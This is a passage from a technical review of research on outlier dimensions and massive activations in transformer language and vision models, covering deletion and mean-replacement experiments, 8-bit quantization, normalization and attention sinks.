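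Extreme parameters did not always make a dimension important. In another BERT-base model, trained from a different random start, dimensions 218 and 674 both met the magnitude criterion, but only removing 218 caused clear damage when each was removed alone. Puccetti and colleagues therefore counted a dimension as an outlier only if removing it also reduced MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as removing other dimensions did. Under that definition, removing any outlier dimension is harmful, so the evidence that a few dimensions are critical has to come from studies that selected them by size alone.

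They also removed two dimensions from a vision transformer, which had a smaller effect. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9% when it sorted images into 100 classes, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% with 10 classes. They found no outlier dimensions in a model of protein sequences or a model of audio, each of which has a vocabulary of only 30 to 40 tokens.

### Token frequency, position and normalization

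Puccetti and colleagues took the small vocabularies as a hint that outlier dimensions come from the uneven frequencies of words in text. They measured the correlation between a token's frequency in the training data and the size of its value in an outlier dimension. In BERT-base, the correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers, so frequency accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in a linear fit. The correlation was much lower for random dimensions.

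The link between frequency and damage holds for only one of the two dimensions. The values of dimension 381 correlate most strongly with frequency in layers 4 to 6, and removing the dimension from one layer at a time does the most damage in those same layers. The values of dimension 308 correlate with frequency in the early layers, but removing it does the most damage near the output.

The same values are also related to attention. Many of BERT's heads show a "vertical" pattern, in which most tokens attend to the same one, often punctuation or one of the special tokens that open and close a text. Tokens that attract attention this way are now called attention sinks. When Puccetti and colleagues removed both outlier dimensions, the vertical bars disappeared from the attention maps of layer 10 in their example. Over 1,500 text sequences, tokens with large values in the outlier dimensions tended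 to receive more attention, except in some of the first and last layers, where the correlation was negative. The researchers suggest that removing the dimensions may damage the model because it can no longer focus on the special tokens, but they did not test this directly.

To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three versions of BERT-medium from the same starting weights, varying how often the training text contained a separator token and how common its ordinary words were.

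| Training text | Intact MNLI accuracy | Most harmful dimension removed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Flattening the word frequencies almost removed the effect, as the frequency explanation predicts. But it also made the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may have less performance to lose. The middle row is harder to explain, because the separator was about ten times rarer in that text, yet removing a single dimension did more than twice as much damage. The researchers suggest that a model with only one harmful outlier may rely on it more. The experiment supports the view that the training data has some influence, but not the title's stronger claim that frequency drives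 the outliers.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, proposed a different source: the learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token's embedding to mark its position in the text. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of these vectors from the fourth position onward, and in every hidden state examined. Dimension 77 is the smallest entry in 88% of the hidden states. Puccetti and colleagues identified the same two dimensions as RoBERTa's outliers.

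When Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa without positional vectors, no outlier dimensions appeared. But the model's perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the version with positional vectors. This experiment has the same weakness as the one on frequency, because the change that removed the outliers also damaged the model, and the damage was far more severe here.

Two other results count against position as a general explanation. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions in BERT's input embeddings, including the positional ones, and the large values still appeared in later layers. The trained model therefore doesn't need the positional vectors to produce the outliers, though they may matter during training. Dettmers and colleagues later found outlier dimensions in GPT-J, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a positional vector to the residual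 stream.

The learned gains and biases aren't necessary either. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained models of about 130 million parameters with several kinds of normalization. They measured how unevenly activation is spread over the *d* dimensions with

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

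where $s_j$ is the root mean square of dimension *j* over all tokens. The result is 1 if all dimensions are equally large and close to *d* if one dominates. It rose sharply during training with every kind of normalization, and it rose the most with a version that has no learned parameters at all. In a model without the standard normalization layers, it stayed far lower. Normalization itself therefore seems to promote outliers, whether or not it has extreme gains. The measure does not separate the two kinds of large value, however, since a massive activation at a single token can also dominate $s_j$.

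Luo and colleagues also deleted outlier dimensions with almost no harm. They set the dimensions to zero in hidden states that BERT and RoBERTa had already computed, averaged the vectors of each sentence and trained a new linear classifier on the averages. On movie-review sentiment, BERT's accuracy changed from 85.9% to 85.4% and RoBERTa's from 88.4% to 88.7%. No later layer processed the altered vectors, and the classifier was trained without the missing dimensions. Together with the recovery after fine-tuning, this suggests that the dimensions hold little information that these tasks need. Deletion inside the model does damage mainly because later layers, whose weights are already fixed, receive inputs unlike those they had in training.

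### Outlier features in larger models

Dettmers and colleagues extended the deletion experiments to next-token prediction models with up to 13 billion parameters. By their criterion, the smallest GPT-2 has one outlier dimension and the 13-billion-parameter model has seven.

In the first test, they zeroed the outlier dimensions in the input to a layer's attention block and recorded the largest attention weight that each token gave. They passed the original attention weights on to the next layer so that errors could not build up. The largest weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average, so attention became much more diffuse. In the second test, they let the altered hidden states run through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random dimensions instead lowered the largest attention weight by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

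The comparison uses equal numbers of random and outlier dimensions, but the random ones have much smaller values. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the median outlier value is −58, while ordinary dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. Zeroing seven outliers therefore changes a hidden state much more than zeroing seven random dimensions. The comparison shows that the outlier dimensions matter more, but it doesn't show that the model is more sensitive to them per unit of change.

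The study's most widely cited claim is that outliers emerge suddenly with scale. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 62% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 28% to 75%. But the 6-billion-parameter model was GPT-J, which a different organization trained with different software. Among the models Meta trained, the jump lies somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, a much wider gap. Dettmers and colleagues also found a smooth increase when they ordered the models by perplexity instead of size.

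Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues later found in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) that outlier dimensions depend on the optimization settings used in pre-training and are not an inevitable result of model size.

Outlier dimensions caused a practical problem for 8-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each number as an integer from −127 to 127. The simplest method divides the largest magnitude in a table of activations by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every value to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest magnitude is 60, the step size is about 0.47. Ordinary values between −3.5 and 3.5 then share only 15 of the 255 available levels, and values with magnitudes below about 0.24 become zero. Using a separate step size for each token barely helps, because the outlier dimensions are large at most tokens.

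With this method, the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of the quantized model half its size. Dettmers and colleagues brought the larger model's perplexity back to 12.45 by keeping the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16-bit precision and using 8 bits for the rest, with a separate scale for each token and each column of weights.

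### Which outliers still matter in newer models

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the deletion in eight newer models, but only in the last layer. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median magnitude over 50,000 text fragments was among the top 1% of all values in that layer. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

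| Model | Outlier dimensions | Intact | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing as many random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Six of the eight models therefore depend on their outliers, although none of them collapses as RoBERTa does. No later layer processes the altered vector here, so the damage has to come from the final scores themselves. The score of a token *t* is a sum over dimensions, which splits into a part from the set *O* of outlier dimensions and a part from all the others:

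$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_{i\in O} u_{t,i}\,h_i + \sum_{i\notin O} u_{t,i}\,h_i$$

Here $u_{t,i}$ is the weight from dimension *i* to token *t* in the final matrix. In five of the models, the outlier part raises the scores of very common tokens such as "the" and "in" almost regardless of context. When Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", its 36 outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the score of "the", and the other 5,084 dimensions have to outweigh that. Without the outliers, the model predicts common tokens less often and predicts 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores almost cancel, which explains why removing them has so little effect.

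This confirms a link between outlier dimensions and token frequency, but in the opposite direction from BERT, which Puccetti and colleagues found predicted common tokens more often after the deletion. The two studies differ in the type of model, the definition of an outlier and the layers affected. Most of the last-layer outliers in the newer models are not outliers in earlier layers, so they are probably a different phenomenon from dimensions 308 and 381, which recur throughout BERT.

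Raman and colleagues changed parameters instead of hidden states. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, they took channels (single gains, or rows of a weight matrix) more than 6, 4 or 2 standard deviations from the mean and replaced them with the mean. Each cell gives the WikiText perplexity after this change, then the perplexity after replacing the same number of random channels. The intact model has a perplexity of 7.83.

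| Parameters | Beyond 6 | Beyond 4 | Beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization gains | 8.35 / 7.83 | 11.42 / 7.91 | 61.95 / 8.04 |
| Query, key and value weights | 7.84 / 7.83 | 7.92 / 7.84 | 10.97 / 14.04 |
| Feed-forward weights | 7.83 / 7.83 | 7.91 / 7.85 | 15.38 / 9.50 |

The normalization gains still matter, as they did in BERT. Setting a dimension's gain to an average value does not delete the dimension, because the blocks still receive it at ordinary strength. Part of the damage in BERT may therefore also have come from losing the special scaling. The most extreme channels in the other matrices hardly matter. At the loosest threshold, replacing outlier channels in the attention weights did less harm than replacing random ones.

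In attention, however, extreme weights are a poor guide to which channels matter. In a separate test, Raman and colleagues picked the 1% of rows in the query matrix that produce unusually large outputs, although the rows themselves look ordinary. Setting these rows to their mean raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 5.57 to 38.9, while doing the same to random rows raised it to 7.5. (The starting perplexity differs from the previous test's, so results can only be compared within each test.) In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.36 to 775, compared with 4.45 for random rows. Changing rows of the key matrix had a similar effect, but changing the corresponding rows of the value matrix did not. The model is therefore much more sensitive to changes in the channels that help determine where a head attends than to changes in the content the head passes on.

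## What happens when massive activations are zeroed or replaced by their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues' test on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, unlike the BERT experiments, changed only the massive activations in a single layer's output.

### One edit per forward pass

The researchers ran each model normally up to the layer whose output first contains massive activations, which is layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. They replaced the massive activations in that output with fixed values, either zero or their mean, and ran the remaining layers as usual. One edit is enough because the middle layers add too little to the affected dimensions to restore the old values.

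The fixed numbers were either zeros or the averages of the same activations over 100 sequences from RedPajama, a large collection of training text. The table gives perplexities on three text collections (Wikipedia articles, web pages and books) and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
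| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tasks have two possible answers and the other two usually have four, so guessing would average about 40%. Both models score slightly below that when their massive activations are set to zero. Perplexity is infinite only if the model gives a correct token a probability of exactly zero. A softmax cannot do that in exact arithmetic, so the infinite values come from the limits of the computer's number format.

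As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of activations whose average magnitudes were close to the median. Performance did not drop.

In CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer from OpenAI, massive activations first appear at layer 13. Zeroing the two largest significantly reduced image classification accuracy, while replacing them with their means caused almost no loss.

### Why the researchers call these values biases

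Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act much like the bias *b* in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, a constant that the layer adds whatever the input *x* is. Zeroing the massive activations made the model collapse, so it depends on their values. Replacing them with their mean removed their variation from text to text but did no harm, so the model apparently doesn't depend on that variation.

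Massive activations vary little relative to their size, which fits this account. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation of the second largest activation (−1,507.0 ± 83.0) is 5.5% of its mean, the same percentage as for the largest. In LLaMA2-13B, both percentages are about 1%. The equal percentages suggest that the two dimensions rise and fall together, as they would if they shared a trigger direction. In absolute terms, however, the variation is large. The variance of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 19,900, compared with 0.36 for an activation at the top-1% position.

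Unlike the bias *b* in a linear layer, which is added to every token, massive activations occur at only one or a few tokens, and in many models the text determines which ones. Mean replacement preserves these locations because it overwrites only values that are already massive. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the exact values, but it doesn't test whether the locations matter. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use the first token because it is present in every text, and delimiters because they have little meaning to lose.

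A broader version of mean replacement also had little effect in DINOv2-reg, a family of vision transformers with four extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The researchers replaced the whole vector of every register, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any of the four model sizes. In the largest model, one of the registers contains the massive activations.

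### The same test in 18 models

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated both edits on a much wider range of models. They zeroed the massive activations at the point where these first appeared, as in the original study. For mean replacement, they used one average for first tokens and another for later tokens, because the values differ greatly in size between the two. They ran every model with and without a BOS token. The table gives WikiText perplexities with BOS.

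| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
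| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | no massive activations | no massive activations |

Zeroing massive activations ruins six of the 17 models that have them and does serious but limited damage to three. In the other eight, perplexity rises by at most 11%, so the collapse of LLaMA2-7B is not typical of all transformers. Replacing the activations with their mean is almost harmless in all 17 models, so this finding generalizes much better.

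The six ruined models fail to different degrees. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 33,000 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 256,000 for Gemma-7B. Both models have perplexities far above that, so they do worse than uniform guessing because they confidently predict wrong tokens. The LLaMA models and OLMo-7B stay below their vocabulary sizes, so they are still slightly better than uniform guessing.

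Model size does not explain the differences. Among the Gemma-3 models, zeroing raises perplexity by 4% in the 1-billion-parameter version, multiplies it by 25 in the 4-billion version and raises it by less than 1% in the 12-billion version. The type of feed-forward block only partly predicts the effect of zeroing. All six ruined models have gated blocks, such as SwiGLU, but so do Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, which zeroing does not ruin.

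Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse, but they describe a weak link between the damage and how the massive activations change across layers. Zeroing tends to do the most damage when the values rise within the first few layers, stay almost constant through the middle and fall within the last few, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-7B, the rise and fall are slightly more gradual, and the damage is moderate. In Falcon-2-11B, the values increase in several steps in the middle layers, and zeroing them does little damage. Gemma-7B is an exception, because zeroing ruins the model even though its magnitudes spike at the last layer instead of following the usual plateau.

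A single edit may remove a larger share of the massive activations in some models than in others, which could partly explain the pattern. If later layers keep adding to the values, zeroing them where they first appear removes only what has built up by then. This could apply to Falcon-2-11B, and also to Phi-2 and OPT, in which the values grow over many layers. It can't be the whole explanation, because the values also grow across the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B, where the same edit raises perplexity more than tenfold. Measuring the largest activations again after the edit would show how much each edit removed.

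*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B develop massive activations in more than one stage. These activations make one token's vector dominate the hidden state, which greatly lowers the state's entropy. Blocking the feed-forward contribution to BOS at one stage only partly reversed this effect, while blocking it at every stage reversed it completely.

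Deletion must also be repeated in hybrid models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* reports that these models' massive activations peak just before each standard attention layer and often shrink in between, so the researchers deleted the four largest values at the input to every such layer. In six models, this lowered average accuracy on eleven benchmarks by a relative 21.9% to 63.6%.

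### The BOS token in the Gemma models

The presence of BOS hardly matters in most of the 18 models, but it does matter in the Gemma models. LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.13 with BOS and 5.12 without it, and zeroing the massive activations is catastrophic either way. Without BOS, Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8,115 after zeroing, where the original study had reported infinity.

| Model | With BOS | With BOS, massive activations zeroed | Without BOS, no other change |
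|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 3.11 × 10⁸ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 122.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 11.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 14.35 |

Without BOS, Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models have no massive activations, and their perplexity is far worse. The Gemma-3 models still have massive activations, but much smaller ones. Results from Gemma-2-9B suggest that leaving out BOS does more than delete massive activations. Zeroing the values while keeping BOS raises the model's perplexity by only 0.7, whereas leaving out BOS raises it by 116. Unless later layers rebuild the zeroed values, most of the 116-point increase must come from losing something else that BOS provides. A deletion experiment on these models that omits BOS starts from a model that is already impaired.

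Mean replacement is also less accurate without BOS. It raises Gemma-3-12B's perplexity from 14.35 to 14.91, which is more than a third of the increase that zeroing causes. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, massive activations also occur at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", so a single average for all later tokens may fit them poorly.

### A control matched in number but not in size

Zeroing a few median-sized values is harmless, but it also changes the hidden state much less. One way to measure the change is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state from the first table of this report, zeroing the four massive activations produces a change of length 3,180. Zeroing four median-sized values produces one of length 0.4, about 8,000 times smaller.

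The control shows that the model needs these particular values, since it can lose four typical ones without harm. But like the comparison with random dimensions in the outlier experiments, it does not show that the model is more sensitive to these values per unit of change. Mean replacement gives a reason to doubt that it is more sensitive. Replacing the two largest activations of LLaMA2-7B with their means typically changes them by a combined length of about 160, which is 400 times the length of the control edit, yet does almost no harm.

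Later studies used similar controls. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroed the largest activations in three small models and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ones.

| Model | Values zeroed | Intact accuracy | Largest zeroed | Random zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
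| ViT Tiny (images) | 4 | 71.9% | 59.4% | 71.7% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | 4 | 63.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 40.6% |

They also made small changes to the inputs, each chosen to alter the prediction. The share of the small GPT's predictions that survived these changes fell from 59.4% to 2.0% when the largest activations were zeroed, but only to 57.3% when random ones were. Zeroing the largest activations therefore made the model much more fragile as well as less accurate. Here too, the comparison does not control for the size of the zeroed values.

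In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues compared masking the first token's largest dimensions with masking the same number of its dimensions at random. They masked between a tenth and half of the dimensions, depending on the task. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 29.1% with the largest dimensions masked and to 57.5% with random ones masked. Random masking is not a clean control, because a random selection can include the spike dimensions. The two masks also remove very different amounts of activation, even though they cover the same number of dimensions.

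Researchers already use size-matched controls with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many separate features. As a control for deleting a chosen set of features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) deletes random others one at a time until the total removed vector is about as long as the vector removed with the chosen set. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) distinguishes matching the total length from matching the length at each token. For LLaMA2-7B, the stricter token-by-token matching would require a change of about 3,040 at one token and 930 at the other.

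Deleting other values can't produce a change that large. In the same hidden state, the tenth-largest magnitude is 45.7, the hundredth-largest is 10.6, and 90% of all values are below about 0.6. These figures imply that the roughly 40,000 remaining activations have a combined length of at most about 620, so zeroing all of them would still change the hidden state much less than zeroing the four massive ones.

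A size-matched control therefore has to add a vector at the same token, such as one of length 3,040 in a random direction. But only the direction of the token's vector matters after normalization, and the two changes turn it by different angles. Adding a perpendicular vector about as long as the original turns it by about 45 degrees, while deleting the massive activations turns it by at least 78 degrees. A stricter control would rotate the token's vector toward random directions by the same angle as the deletion and measure perplexity each time.

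In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) show that matching interventions by size can change a conclusion. They doubled the output weights for the largest channel in a model with 51 million parameters and continued training. Within 300 steps, training removed 73% of the resulting excess in the token's root mean square, compared with a pullback of about 20% for a small random channel. When they instead scaled up the 16 largest channels together to produce the same initial excess, training removed 71%. The response therefore depended on the token's overall magnitude rather than on which channel had caused it, although the comparison with the small channel had suggested that training regulates massive activations in a special way.

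That experiment measured recovery during training, not damage to predictions, so it doesn't settle whether deletion is harmful because of the size of the change or because of the dimensions involved. The random-vector test by Mao and colleagues showed that the dimension does matter for creating massive activations.

McClendon and colleagues also explain why a matched comparison is difficult in a finished model. It needs other channels of similar size, which disappear during training. Early in the training of Pythia-410M, there are no big gaps in magnitude among the largest channels. By the end, magnitude drops 17-fold between the few largest channels and the next one down. Researchers might therefore be able to run the missing test on an early checkpoint, by zeroing several channels of similar size one at a time and comparing the perplexities, but the result might not hold for the fully trained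 model.

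## How normalization and attention spread the damage to other tokens

Zeroing the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B changes the hidden state at only two tokens, but predictions must fail at many others too. Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8,977 after this change. If only two predictions in each 4,096-token sequence had failed, each would have needed a loss of about 15,000 to produce that perplexity, while uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.

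The damage can reach other tokens only through attention, because normalization and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Each attention head computes a key vector and a value vector from the spike token, and the spike token affects later tokens through these vectors. The effect of the deletion on later tokens therefore depends on how the two vectors change.

### The vector before and after zeroing

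An illustrative vector, with spikes about as large as those at the first token of LLaMA2-7B, shows what the next block receives. It has 4,096 dimensions. Two of them hold spikes of 2,600 and 1,500, and the other 4,094 hold values with a magnitude of about 0.5. The spikes contribute 9,010,000 to the sum of squares, and all the other dimensions together contribute only about 1,020. RMSNorm therefore divides every value by

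$$\sqrt{\frac{9{,}010{,}000 + 1{,}020}{4{,}096}} \approx 46.9$$

Once the spikes are zero, the divisor is only 0.5.

| | First spike | Second spike | Each other dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, intact | 2,600 | 1,500 | 0.5 |
| After RMSNorm, intact | 55 | 32 | 0.01 |
| Residual stream, spikes zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After RMSNorm, spikes zeroed | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The edit did not change the other 4,094 values in the residual stream, but after normalization they are about 94 times larger than before. The normalized vectors before and after the edit both have a length of 64, but the angle between them is more than 89 degrees, so the block receives an almost entirely different input. The example leaves out the learned gains, which enlarge or shrink individual dimensions. LayerNorm would give nearly the same result, because it also divides all dimensions by one number that depends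 mostly on the spikes.

Real models show the same pattern. In layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the normalized vectors of the two spike tokens each have two large entries, with the rest close to zero. The two vectors are nearly the same, although the massive activations at the period are only about a third as large as those at the first token. If both spikes in the example shrink to a third, to 867 and 500, RMSNorm still turns them into 55 and 32, because its output depends only on the ratio between the spikes. That ratio is almost fixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of the spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B differ from each other before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

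### How a spike token becomes an attention sink

A head computes the key of the spike token by multiplying the normalized vector by its key matrix. In the example, this gives approximately

$$k_s \approx 55\,w_a + 32\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns of the key matrix that read the two spike dimensions. The other 4,094 entries have a combined length of only 0.7, compared with 64 for the two spikes. The key is therefore almost the same in every text, apart from the rotation by which the LLaMA models encode position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space.

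Because this key is predictable, training can adjust a head's query weights to match it. In heads that produce sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, while in heads without sinks the two distances are about equal. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced the match in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B to dimensions 58 and 122 of the queries and keys.

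The scores for the spike token don't have to be large, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the average scores between ordinary tokens are often negative, while those for spike tokens are slightly positive. If the score for the sink is higher than the scores for *n* other tokens by the same gap *g*, the sink's attention weight is

$$p_s = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-g}}$$

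If the sink's attention logit is 10 higher than that of each of 999 other tokens, the sink gets 95.7% of the attention. It gets 12.9% if the gap is 5, and 0.1% if there is no gap.

A sink can form at positions other than the first. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports an experiment that forced the token at position 16 to concentrate its attention on itself, as the first token always does. The share of heads in which this token received more than 30% of the attention on average rose from 0.7% to 84.0% in Llama-2-7B and from 0.1% to 74.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, while the first token remained a sink in both. In Mistral-7B the share rose only from 3.7% to 15.1%. These results support the explanation of how periods and newlines become spike tokens, since those tokens also attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

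### A destination that adds almost nothing

The value vector of a sink is usually small. An and colleagues found this in most heads and layers of LLaMA2-7B, and the survey by Su and colleagues lists similar findings for other models, including OLMo. To see why this matters, split a head's output at token *t* into the part from the sink and the part from all other tokens:

$$o_t = p_{t,s}\,v_s + (1-p_{t,s})\,\bar v_t$$

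Here $\bar v_t$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. If $v_s$ is close to zero, the sink only scales down the rest of the output. When the sink receives 95.7% of the attention, the head's output is about 4.3% of $\bar v_t$, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The head can still contribute at tokens whose queries match another key better.

An and colleagues therefore describe sinks as scaling factors that depend on the context, while Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as biases. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", they computed what the two spike tokens of LLaMA2-7B add to the attention output and found nearly the same vector at every token. The formula allows both effects, since the first term can add a constant vector while the second shrinks everything else. Which effect is larger depends on the length of $v_s$ and can differ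 between heads.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how to tell the two apart. They call a sink a "NOP", after the computer instruction that does nothing, if it lets a head add almost nothing, and a "broadcast" sink if it adds a shared vector to many tokens. They also proved that a NOP sink must have a small value vector. Suppose a head gives at least a share 1 − ε of its attention to the sink, its output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than *V*. Then

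$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the sink gets 95% of the attention and the output is at most a tenth as long as *V*, the sink's value vector can be at most 16% as long as *V*. A longer one would push the output over that limit, because the other tokens get only 5% of the attention, which is too little to cancel it.

To test the idea causally, they trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some tokens the correct output was the unchanged input, so the head had to add nothing, and at the others it had to cancel the input completely. The first token was the same in every sequence and did not count toward the error, so the head could use it as a sink. After training, tokens that needed no update gave the first token 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. The first token's value vector was about 1/125 as long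 as an ordinary one. The table shows the effect of changing the sink in the trained head. The last two columns give the typical size of the change in the output.

| Change to the sink | Error | Output change where no update was needed | Output change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Value replaced by an ordinary one | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
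| Attention to it moved to other tokens | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Setting the sink's value to zero made no difference, so the head used no information stored there. The head did need the value to stay small and the sink to keep receiving attention. Deleting a spike in a language model can break both conditions, because the key and the value are computed from the same normalized vector.

Fesser and colleagues found both types of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. NOP-like sinks are concentrated in the early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones. In those early and middle layers, the value vectors of NOP-like sinks are less than a fifth of the normal length. In pretrained vision transformers, zeroing the values of NOP-like sinks had little effect on the final image representation, but giving them ordinary values or removing the attention to them changed it much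 more. Zeroing the values of broadcast sinks also changed it substantially. Replacing them with the head's average sink value or the value from another image did much less harm than using an ordinary value, as one would expect if the sink adds a bias that hardly depends on the image.

These experiments support both accounts, but only indirectly for language models. They used vision transformers, in which every token can attend to every other, and measured changes in image representations rather than prediction errors.

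### What deletion does to the key and the value

When the spikes are gone, the key in the example is determined by the other 4,094 entries rather than by $w_a$ and $w_b$. Those entries are now 94 times their former size after normalization, and the key's direction depends on the token. The queries of later tokens aren't especially aligned with this key, so the score gap shrinks or disappears. If the gap falls from 10 to 0 in the example with 999 other tokens, the share of $\bar v_t$ in the output rises from 4.3% to 99.9%. The head then adds a vector 23 times larger than before to the residual stream of each later token.

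The value vector changes for the same reason and is probably no longer small. If later tokens still attend to the former spike token, the head copies ordinary content from it to all of them. This was the most harmful change in the single-head experiment.

In LLaMA2-7B, 960 heads in layers 3 to 32 attend to the altered token, although not all of them have attention sinks. Their outputs change the later tokens' residual streams, from which the next layer computes its queries, keys and values. An error at one token can therefore grow with depth even though nobody edits the other tokens.

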